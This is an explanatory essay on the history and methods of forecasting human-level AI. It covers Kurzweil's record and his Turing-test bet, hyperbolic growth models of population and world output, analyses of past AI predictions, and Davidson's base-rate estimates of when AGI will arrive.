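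Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) had already made a similar point. It argued that the Human Genome Project, one of Kurzweil's favorite examples, was unusual because its difficulty was linear. The last part of the genome was no harder to read than the first, so faster machines finished the job on time. In speech recognition, by contrast, each small gain in accuracy took much more effort than the last.

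In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed, because its design has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome holds about 50 million bytes once repetition is removed, and that roughly half of that describes the brain. This is too little to specify a trillion connections separately, so he concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns.

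This is a good answer to the claim that every circuit is unique, but a weaker one to the complexity brake, which concerns how long scientists need to find the patterns. A short set of instructions can be very hard to work out from the finished product, especially when living cells interpret them in ways that biologists only partly understand.

Neuroscience has so far gone more as Allen and Greaves expected, but AI hasn't, because developers made rapid progress by the third route, building something from scratch. The complexity brake is therefore still a strong objection to Kurzweil's method, but no longer a strong reason to think human-level AI can't arrive by 2045.

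### Scoring the predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to trust his later dates. In 1999 he published long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions, judging 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* and many other articles repeat the resulting 86% accuracy rate, which counts the first two groups as correct.

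Stuart Armstrong, who had also studied the 95 predictions with Sotala, asked volunteers to grade the lists instead. They found the predictions for 2009 roughly evenly divided between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought was pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead.

He repeated the exercise for 2019 with more people. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, he split the text into 105 statements and recruited 46 volunteers, 34 of whom returned their grades. Those 34 made 3,078 assessments in total, and 24 of them graded every statement.

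| Grade | Share of assessments for 2019 |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Some of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' comes from how people count and grade predictions. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's report on the 2009 predictions, noted that Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently. Readers can also disagree about whether "people use X" means everyone, most people or a few. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be right gave Kurzweil 10% to 20% for 2009, compared with about half under Armstrong's method. These differences make his 86% hard to compare with other scores, but they can't easily explain why volunteers using the same method rated the 20-year predictions so much lower than the 10-year ones.

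The 2019 score is also less informative than a count of 105 statements suggests, because many of them failed for shared reasons. One mistake about virtual reality made a whole group of predictions false. Slashdot's list of misses includes phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes and a fully convincing "tactile environment" that people could enter.

Kurzweil's record on gadgets is only weak evidence about superintelligence in 2045. Whether people wear displays in their glasses depends on prices, comfort and fashion, which matter little to whether a machine can do research. Someone could predict gadgets badly and still predict AI well, and one of Armstrong's readers thought Kurzweil's software predictions were better than those about hardware and biology. The record does count against trusting his timing in general, since his errors about virtual reality all involved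 expecting too much too soon. The intermediate steps of his argument are a better test. He was too early about the $1,000 brain and brain models, but roughly right about computers that read.

### What would count as success in 2029

Kurzweil repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he still considered 2029 accurate for both human-level intelligence and artificial general intelligence. For 2045, he predicted that merging brains with AI would expand intelligence a millionfold, whereas he had earlier predicted a billionfold expansion. At one doubling a year, a threshold a thousand times lower should be reached about ten years earlier. He kept the year anyway, which suggests that he did not derive it from the size of the expansion.

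The event Kurzweil predicts for 2029 has also varied. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), his claim is that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That is much more demanding than passing the Turing test, which involves only typed conversation, so a machine could pass it without being able to repair a roof.

The most precise version of Kurzweil's 2029 prediction is a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who wagered that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), each of three judges interviews three humans and one computer by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human, and their median ranking of its humanness must be at least as high as their median ranking for two of the three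 people.

Programs have passed much easier tests. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, persuaded a third of its judges that it was human. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil refused to claim victory, posted his own disappointing conversation with the program, and expected a long period of dubious claims. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen described a better test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Judges talked to a person and a program at the same time and had to pick the person.

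| | Eugene Goostman, 2014 | GPT-4.5, 2025 | Kapor bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5 minutes | 5 minutes, with a person alongside | 2 hours per contestant |
| Result needed | Fool 30% of judges | Seem human at least as often as the person | Fool 2 of 3 judges and rank level with 2 of 3 people |
| Outcome | 33% | 73% | Deadline is the end of 2029 |

Two hours gives a skilled judge time to return to earlier answers, teach the contestant something new and look for inconsistencies. GPT-4.5's success over five minutes is therefore weak evidence that it would have won the bet. It is stronger evidence against any prediction made in 2002 that fluent conversation was many decades away.

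In July 2025, traders in Manifold's prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60% chance. AI has improved a lot since then, but to pass the test a computer must also avoid showing more knowledge or speed than a person would, and companies have little reason to train their best models to pass as ordinary people. Kurzweil could therefore lose the bet even if AI is better than most people at intellectual work by 2029. He could also win the bet but be wrong about his broader claim, if robots still can't do the physical jobs that people can.

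## Dates from the growth of population and world output

Kurzweil had to choose which point on his curve marked the Singularity, because exponential growth never reaches infinity. Some other growth equations reach infinity at a calculable date. Forecasters have fitted such equations to world population and to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything people produce in a year. These forecasts didn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power, and the best-known early one had nothing to do with AI.

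### How an equation produces a date

Suppose a population N grows according to

**dN/dt = aN^(1+b)**

Its percentage growth rate is then proportional to N^b. If b is 0, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is above 0, the rate rises as the population gets larger, which is called hyperbolic growth. Dividing both sides by N^(1+b) and integrating from today's population, N₀, gives

**(N₀^(−b) − N^(−b)) / b = at**

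As N approaches infinity, N^(−b) approaches 0, so the time left is

**t = 1 / (a × b × N₀^b) = 1 / (b × today's growth rate)**

A population growing by 2% a year would become infinite in 50 years if b is 1, and in 100 years if b is 0.5. When b is 1, each doubling takes half the remaining time, as in Yudkowsky's halving series.

Forecasters who use this equation need to show that the growth rate rises with size and that the cause will last until the predicted date. They don't have to estimate a threshold, because the threshold is infinity.

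### Friday, November 13, 2026

Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics, published the most famous date of this kind in *Science* in November 1960, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster's team suggested that humans might be different. People can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula, in which t is the year:

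**N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99**

The formula fitted the data with a typical error of 7%, and it reaches infinity on November 13, 2026, von Foerster's birthday. The exact day was a joke, since the margin of error was 5.5 years either way. Von Foerster and his co-authors predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Their serious purpose was to argue that society should control its birth rate and limit the average family to slightly more than two children.

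They also argued that the method was reliable because, using the population data of their times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This shows that the curve had described population growth for a long time, but not that the causes of that growth would continue.

World population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion. For the start of 2020, the formula already gives 1.79 × 10^11 / 6.87^0.99, or 26.6 billion people, more than three times the real number.

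| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

The forecast failed because women began having fewer children, from about five each in the early 1960s to about 2.3 by 2020. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) dates the peak of population growth to 1968, eight years after von Foerster's team published. This timing fits Chislenko's point that forecasters are drawn to quantities near their peak.

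The growth rate fell below the formula's during the 1970s, but the population took much longer to fall behind. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that the population was still ahead of the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Anyone who checked only population size would have thought the forecast was on track about twenty years after its central assumption had failed.

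In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2000) applied the same method to economic data as well as population and got a different date, placing the singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson thought that world output might have followed a series of exponential curves instead of one hyperbolic curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted such a model to 54 estimates of world product going back to two million BC. Each curve, or "mode", has a fixed doubling time, and a faster mode eventually overtakes the previous one. The table shows the version he preferred.

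| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

Hanson then assumed that the next transition would resemble the earlier ones. The new modes in his data, including an earlier one based on the growth of animal brains, were roughly 150 to 240 times faster than the modes they replaced. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by these numbers gives a new doubling time for the world economy of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

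The timing is much less certain. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson wrote the paper. He got later dates, 2067 and 2075, by counting how many times each mode's own output had doubled instead of the whole economy's. Both methods seem reasonable, but they give dates at least 70 years apart.

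Hanson also tested what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. A model with four simple exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth and put the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that that model's estimates of timing were less reliable than those of growth rates.

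Growth since then hasn't matched the preferred model either. The model implies that by 2020 the economy should have been doubling about every 12.5 years, but the most recent doubling in Roodman's data took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

Hanson's other estimates varied too. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), Hanson expected a faster growth mode within about 50 years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, from the same month, he used a different model, based on the supply of investment, and suggested about a century and a half. In a later restatement, *Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2006), he expected the new mode within about seven doublings. He equated these with 70 years, but he also put the current doubling time at about 15 years, in which case seven doublings would take 105 years.

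### Changing history to test a model

Hanson's model extrapolates a pattern without explaining its causes. In *Non-causal models*, Armstrong (2012) proposed testing such models for what he called counterfactual resilience. The tester imagines that history had gone differently in some way the model ignores, then checks whether the model's prediction would still make sense.

Hanson's inputs could easily have been different. With more nutritious wild crops and more animals suited to domestication, people might have started farming much earlier. A Greek city might have had an industrial revolution. In either case, an economist using Hanson's method would predict a different date for AI, even though AI would be just as hard to build.

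AI could also have been easier or harder to build without any change in the inputs to Hanson's method. Armstrong imagined humans descended from a hibernating species, whose brains might be easy to preserve and slice. Engineers might then have copied human minds into computers in the 1960s or 1970s. Earlier economic growth could have been exactly the same, so Hanson's method would not have predicted this.

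Armstrong concluded that Hanson's model and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns fail the test, while Moore's law passes. He considered what would have happened to Moore's law if Intel had gone bankrupt early or if nobody had discovered photolithography, the technique for printing circuits on chips. It wasn't clear that either change would have stopped the trend.

Armstrong and Sotala explained that the purpose of the test is to reveal hidden assumptions. A model that fails it isn't necessarily wrong. For example, if the industrial revolution required Protestantism, and Protestantism arose by luck, then the date of the industrial revolution was also luck and can't be part of a regular pattern. Anyone who accepts Hanson's model has to reject at least one of those premises. His hidden assumption is that farming and industry were bound to appear at roughly the times they did.

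Some evidence supports this. A commenter on *Non-causal models* pointed out that people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, after a couple of million years of hunting. Another commenter thought the end of the last glacial period explained the coincidence. If so, the timing depended on the climate, which Hanson's model leaves out, rather than on luck in each place.

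Moore's law may also have had an easier test. Armstrong admitted that nobody really knows what causes it, so it is hard to think of a change that would break it. A trend can therefore pass the test because people understand it poorly. Another commenter suggested that the real difference was the amount of evidence, since Moore's law had held for about 25 doublings and Hanson had only four cases.

### Roodman's median of 2047

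David Roodman, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, went back to a single accelerating curve but applied it to output instead of population. His data, in 1990 dollars, begin in 10,000 BC, when he estimates that four million people each produced about $400 a year, for a total of $1.6 billion. They end in 2019 with $73.6 trillion.

Roodman gave an economic reason why growth should speed up. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per year.

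1. Over a generation, people invest enough to double labor, capital and skills, which doubles output. They also double technology, which doubles output again, to 4.
2. With four times the output, they can invest four times as much over the next generation. Each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6.
3. Tripling labor, capital and skills triples output, and tripling technology triples it again. Output rises ninefold, to 36.

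Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. Economists avoid this acceleration in standard growth models by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much people invest in it.

Roodman also added randomness to his model. Earlier researchers had usually drawn a smooth curve and treated events such as the Black Death as errors around it. In Roodman's model, a shock changes the size of the economy, which then changes how fast it grows. As a result, the economy exploded by 3000 BC in one simulation that started in 10,000 BC, but still hadn't by AD 5000 in others.

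When he ran the model forward from 2019, the probability that output would never become infinite was 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible. The median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side.

That range covers random events and errors in fitting the model's parameters, but not the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. Roodman found evidence that the equation is at least incomplete. When he fitted the model only to the data before each date, output was much higher than predicted in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and lower than predicted for all four values since 1990. If the model were correct, the prediction errors should have been scattered at random.

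Accounting for the recent slowdown in growth moves Roodman's date from 2047 to 2068, outside his 95% range. He estimates b at about 0.55. With that value, a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 would need output to have been growing by more than 6% a year in 2019, but it had grown by about 3.7% a year since 2000. Putting the actual rate into the formula gives 1 / (0.55 × 0.037), or 49 years from 2019.

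Roodman doesn't treat 2047 as a forecast. He considers infinite output impossible and thinks the prediction shows that the model stops working under extreme conditions, partly because real innovations take time to spread. Still, he thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the model. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI. But when he added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He concluded that the future is unstable and could turn out in many ways.

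### How much can ancient data show?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) raised two main objections to the claim that growth was hyperbolic before modern times.

First, the ancient data are extremely unreliable. The economist Michael Kremer used population estimates in an influential 1993 paper on hyperbolic growth. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The better-supported archaeological data fitted the hypothesis poorly, though he didn't think they settled the question.

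The second is that the acceleration in growth around the industrial revolution may have been a one-time change instead of part of a trend thousands of years old. In that case, there is much less reason to expect another acceleration, and the equation gives no date.

In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show much, since a 50% error in the starting population could change the conclusion. But discarding them also removes evidence against continuous acceleration. He thought a model of steady but random acceleration was simpler than one with several separate modes, and fitted the better data since 1500 much more closely.

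Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also produce rising growth after 1500. Crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and corn, may also have caused part of the increase. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b was 1, although any value above 0 leads to infinity. He still thought that growth might well have accelerated in separate episodes, and that those episodes might all be in the past.

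The dispute weakens the case for a particular year more than the case for another acceleration. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* points out that growth has undisputedly been far faster since the industrial revolution than before it. If a new mode of growth caused this, there could be another. But forecasters can't use a trend to date the next change without knowing whether the last one was part of that trend.

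### Replacing the missing researchers

AI might restore the feedback between economic output and new ideas that falling fertility broke. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Now people in richer countries usually have fewer children, so economic growth no longer produces more potential researchers in the same way. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that AI could revive the old trend by turning money into researchers. If a program can do a researcher's job, a company can buy more computers and run more copies. Some recent models of AI progress apply similar feedback to AI research itself.

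In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as the whole economy growing by more than 30% a year. Standard growth models typically predict it if machines can replace workers very effectively, because people can then invest output in more machines, which produce more output.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results depend on a "knife edge". Suppose machines do all the work and output is proportional to K^α, where K is the amount of capital. If people invest a fixed share of output and nothing wears out, capital follows the equation at the start of this section, with b equal to α − 1. Output then reaches infinity at a finite date if α is slightly above 1, but if α is slightly below 1, growth gradually slows and output stays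 finite at every date.

This objection is strong against predictions of infinite output but weaker against predictions of very fast growth. If α is 0.95, a thousandfold increase in capital reduces the growth rate by only about 30%, for example from 30% a year to 21%.

These models describe what could happen once machines can do researchers' work, but they don't predict when that will be. Forecasters can't take that date from Roodman's projection of 2047, because he extrapolated a trend that depended on the feedback between output and population. Falling fertility has already weakened that feedback, so output can return to his curve only if something like AI arrives soon enough to replace the feedback.

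## What collections of past predictions show

The famous forecasts discussed so far may not be typical. Armstrong and Sotala studied a much larger collection, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered from the literature for the Singularity Institute. It contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, most of which gave no date. Some of the undated ones described the consequences of human-level AI, such as mass unemployment if it was cheap to copy. Others were plans for building AI, or arguments that nobody could. The remaining 95 predicted when AI would match humans, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year.

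One of the paper's main findings was that experts predicted much the same dates as non-experts. That finding later turned out to rest on a misread spreadsheet column, but much of the paper doesn't depend on it.

### How people arrive at a date

Armstrong and Sotala sorted the arguments into six kinds.

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Work out the result from its causes | A physicist calculates where a ball will land |
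| Non-causal model | Extend a trend without knowing what drives it | Moore's law |
| Outside view | Treat AI as another case of a known pattern | Kurzweil expects AI to improve exponentially because other computing technologies have |
| Philosophical argument | Reason about what minds or machines must be like | John Lucas argues from Gödel's theorem that machines can't match minds |
| Expert authority | Trust an expert's judgment | Good's guess of 1978 |
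| Non-expert authority | Trust someone from outside the field | A historian or chief executive gives an opinion about AI |

Many forecasters mix these methods. Armstrong and Sotala thought that Kurzweil used a trend, an outside view and a causal model, but that the main evidence for his law was still his own expertise.

Even a forecaster with a model needs judgment to decide whether computing speed is the right thing to track. Armstrong and Sotala therefore looked at research on when experts' judgment is reliable. Experts do well when they get quick feedback, repeat the same task many times, and can break the problem into parts. It also helps if they can analyze the problem objectively and their subject doesn't keep changing.

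Someone who predicted in 1975 that AI would arrive in 2000 had to wait 25 years to find out whether that one prediction was right, while a weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained and makes the same kind of forecast hundreds of times a year. The only condition Armstrong and Sotala found that clearly favored AI forecasters was that people expect them to make some errors.

Forecasters can improve their chances of being right by splitting the problem into parts, building a model, or making predictions that can be checked early. Moravec and Bostrom did this for hardware, and Kurzweil published predictions for each decade. Armstrong and Sotala were surprised by how many people did none of these things and just gave a date that felt right.

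The experts also disagreed, often by fifty years. If people with the same training predict such different dates, their predictions probably don't come from the training. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concludes only that many individual predictions must be wrong by decades, and that the predictions as a group could still be informative. The group is informative only if the errors roughly cancel, and they won't if most of the people who publish dates are optimists.

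### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind from insight by the kind of work that remains. Grind can include creative work. Making a video game, for example, takes design, art and programming, yet the release dates studios predict are usually only somewhat too early. Moore's law is the clearest example of grind, because it combines the work of so many engineers that one team's failure hardly affects the total.

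A single missing idea can hold up the whole effort. If AI needs new insights, nobody knows what they are, whereas mathematicians know what they have to prove to settle the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster could be more confident if any one of several possible insights would be enough, but would need some reason to believe this.

Forecasters who argue "Moore's law, hence AI" assume that building AI takes only sustained work and no new ideas. If a new idea is needed, the year when computers match the brain's speed is at best the earliest possible date for AI.

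Armstrong and Sotala thought that forecasts of whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and simulating it, were among the few to argue convincingly that only steady engineering work remains. Engineers would need better scanners and faster computers, but they wouldn't have to understand how intelligence works.

AI progress over the last fifteen years doesn't fit neatly into either category. Much of it came from using more computing power and data, which is grind. But nearly all large language models use the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Someone extrapolating computer speed in 1998 could not have predicted when it would appear.

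### The misread column

The paper divided the 95 predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts, then counted how many years away each person had predicted AI to be.

| Label in the paper | Predictions | AI in 16 to 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 62 | 21 (34%) |
| Non-expert | 33 | 13 (39%) |

Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012. Most were made before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when enthusiasm for AI collapsed. Their waiting times, from the prediction to the predicted date, covered a similar range to those of the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts' predictions and from failed ones.

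Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, found the mistake four years later. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert, but did have one for how the person had arrived at the prediction. Exactly 62 entries in that column read "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had probably misread this column.

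"Expert authority" appears to cover experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, and non-experts who relied on experts. The other 33 predictions came from experts who gave an argument and from non-experts. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two other researchers appeared in both groups because each had given reasons on one occasion but not on another. The journalist Brad Darrach was classified as an expert, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter as a non-expert.

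The comparison of experts with non-experts fails. The spreadsheet does compare predictions that rest on expert authority with other predictions, and shows little difference, but Grace thought this was hard to learn from. Kurzweil, for example, gives much the same date whether or not he mentions hardware.

The other results don't use the column, so they don't change. Predictions differ by many decades, and 34 of the 95 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The arguments about feedback and grind are also unaffected, since they don't depend on the data.

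Armstrong sorted the predictors again using AI Impacts' categories. "AGI researchers" are people who work on artificial general intelligence rather than AI for particular tasks.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The main difference is between people who work on AGI or write about the future and people who don't. The samples are tiny. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* includes only 13 AGI researchers, so the 54% figure probably represents seven people.

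Among predictions made since 2000, the median date for AGI researchers was 2033, 18 years earlier than for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may have better information about how close AGI is, but people who already think it is close are also more likely to spend their careers on it. Either explanation could account for the gap, and these figures can't show which is right.

### Old predictions and failed predictions

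AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that the comparison with failed predictions is also skewed, because predictions with short deadlines fail sooner and are therefore overrepresented among known failures.

Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, as have two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of these six failures are ten-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions are. The failed predictions therefore look more optimistic than the whole collection, even though the mix of predictions was the same each year.

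Armstrong and Sotala found that failed predictions look like predictions as a whole. If so, people's habits have probably changed, which weakens the argument that current forecasters are repeating the old mistakes.

A better test is to compare older predictions with newer ones directly, as AI Impacts did with an edited version of the data. It removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. People writing before 2000 expected to wait about as long for AI as people writing after it. The share who expected AI within any given number of years differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic, all placing AI less than thirty years away.

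This similarity is a mild warning sign. If people say "thirty years" in 1990 and again in 2010, they may not be using any of the evidence from the years in between. But repeating the estimate isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who has no idea how hard a problem is can reasonably push the date back after each year of failure, because each one makes it more likely that the problem is hard.

### Public statements and surveys

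People chose to publish most of the predictions in the collection. AI Impacts compared these public statements with surveys of similar people. The median date was 2040 in a survey at AGI-09, a 2009 conference, and 2033 in public statements by AGI researchers. For people outside AI, the median was 2085 in a survey and 2062 in public statements. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the matching statements, and the rest gave similar dates. AI Impacts put the overall difference at around a decade.

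The likely reason is that people who expect AI in twenty years have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in 150 years, because their forecast is more exciting. Vinge, Moravec, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky all published their dates, and later writers remember them partly because the dates were bold. A reader who knows only these famous forecasts will probably think informed people expected AI sooner than they actually did.

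The record of past predictions matters most for dates given without an argument, since the only evidence for such a date is that an informed person believes it. The record doesn't make any particular argument wrong.

### Do people predict the Singularity just before they die?

Some skeptics suspect that forecasters choose dates that would save their own lives. In 1993, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted when humans would copy their minds into computers. She had plotted each predicted date against the year the forecaster would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case.

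Maes didn't keep her data. Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, tried to repeat her work with a new list of Singularity predictions. Kelly's law states that most favorable predictions about future technology are for dates within the predictor's lifetime. He named the idea after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed similar hopes about other technologies.

Kelly's version is a much weaker claim than Maes's, and his evidence for it was weak too. Half of the people on his list expected the Singularity within their lifetimes, assuming they would live to 100. On that assumption, a 40-year-old's prediction fits Kelly's version if the date is less than 60 years away, as it is in most published predictions. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts, so he fits Kelly's version but is 27 years over the age of 70 in Maes's.

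Critics also complained that the list turned ranges into single years. It gave 2004 for Bostrom, the earliest of his hardware dates, and 2005 for Yudkowsky, the start of a range that ran to 2020. Marvin Minsky appeared under 2070, although he had also said "5 to 500 years". The list left out people such as Good, who had described the same event without calling it the Singularity. The critics suggested choosing a group by some other criterion, such as knowledge of AI, and asking each person for a range.

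Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they had collected, and only 12 of these dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 17% would have done so by chance if the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after. If people did choose dates near the end of their lives, older people should predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

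These tests count strongly against the claim for human-level AI, but less against what Maes actually said. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that the Singularity or copying a mind into a computer might save someone from death fairly directly, whereas human-level AI might not. Wishful thinking could therefore affect predictions of the first two more, and nobody has tested those predictions with good data.

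### From failure to a base rate

Fifteen failed predictions show only that fifteen people were wrong about a date, not how likely transformative AI is in the next ten years. Forecasters can estimate that likelihood roughly from a base rate, which is how often similar projects have succeeded.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asked what probability of AGI by a certain year should be given by an imaginary person who has been in isolation since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. The person knows only how much effort researchers have made and that they haven't yet built AGI. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

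The simplest version of his method treats each year as one attempt.

1. Choose a probability of 1/k that the first year succeeds.
2. Each failure suggests that the problem is harder than it might have been. After m years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/(k + m).
3. The chance that the next year also fails is therefore (k + m − 1)/(k + m). For the year after that it is (k + m)/(k + m + 1), and so on.
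4. Multiply these together for n years. Almost everything cancels, which leaves (k + m − 1)/(k + m + n − 1) as the chance that every year fails.

Subtracting this from 1 gives

**chance of success within n more years = n / (k + m + n − 1)**

Davidson preferred a k of 300. By the end of 2026, researchers will have failed to build AGI for 70 years, so the chance of AGI in the following ten years is 10 / (300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or about 2.6%.

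The table shows how much the answer depends on k.

| First-year chance | Chance in the first 10 years | Chance in the 10 years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI should greatly lower the estimate of someone who started out very optimistic, but barely change the estimate of someone who started out doubtful. The long record of failure is therefore the wrong evidence for arguing that AGI must be far away. According to Davidson, the failures alone can't justify a probability below about 5% that AGI arrives between 2020 and 2036. Anyone with a lower figure must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds of years.

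### Where the 300 comes from

The row for 1/2 corresponds to the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Davidson rejected it for AGI because it gives researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year. The result also depends on how much time counts as one attempt. The chance of success in the first decade is 91% with one-year attempts, 83% with two-year attempts and 99% with one-month attempts.

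He looked for a more reasonable starting chance in four groups of comparable cases.

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build.** He found 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from this list, he gave such a project a 25% chance within a century, which implies 1/300. He thought this group was the most relevant.
- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** If there have been two so far, the chance of another in a typical recent year is low, and the chance that it is AGI is lower still. This suggested less than 1/130.
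- **Other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020.** If each had a high chance, the method would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. This suggested less than 1/100.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians solve about one in 170 of the open ones each year. The data is the best of the four, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

Davidson favored values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, but he called all of these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's value could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

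Davidson's starting date of 1956 matters less. With a k of 300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 4.2% if the count begins in 1956 and 4.8% if it begins in 2000. Starting in 5000 BC gives 0.2%, but that treats a year in ancient Egypt as equal to a year of modern research. After giving less weight to periods of slow progress, Davidson got about 3%.

### Counting researchers and computing power

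A calendar year is a poor measure of effort if the field is growing, so Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as one attempt. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the total number of researchers in the United States, so attempts at AGI were accumulating unusually fast. Counting attempts this way raised the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

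He then counted each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. To compare this with research, he used an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for one image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years. Efficiency on that task had therefore doubled about five and a half times while the total amount of research roughly doubled once. He assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $100 million to $100 billion by 2036. He got 15% after including some rough comparisons with the computing done by brains and by evolution.

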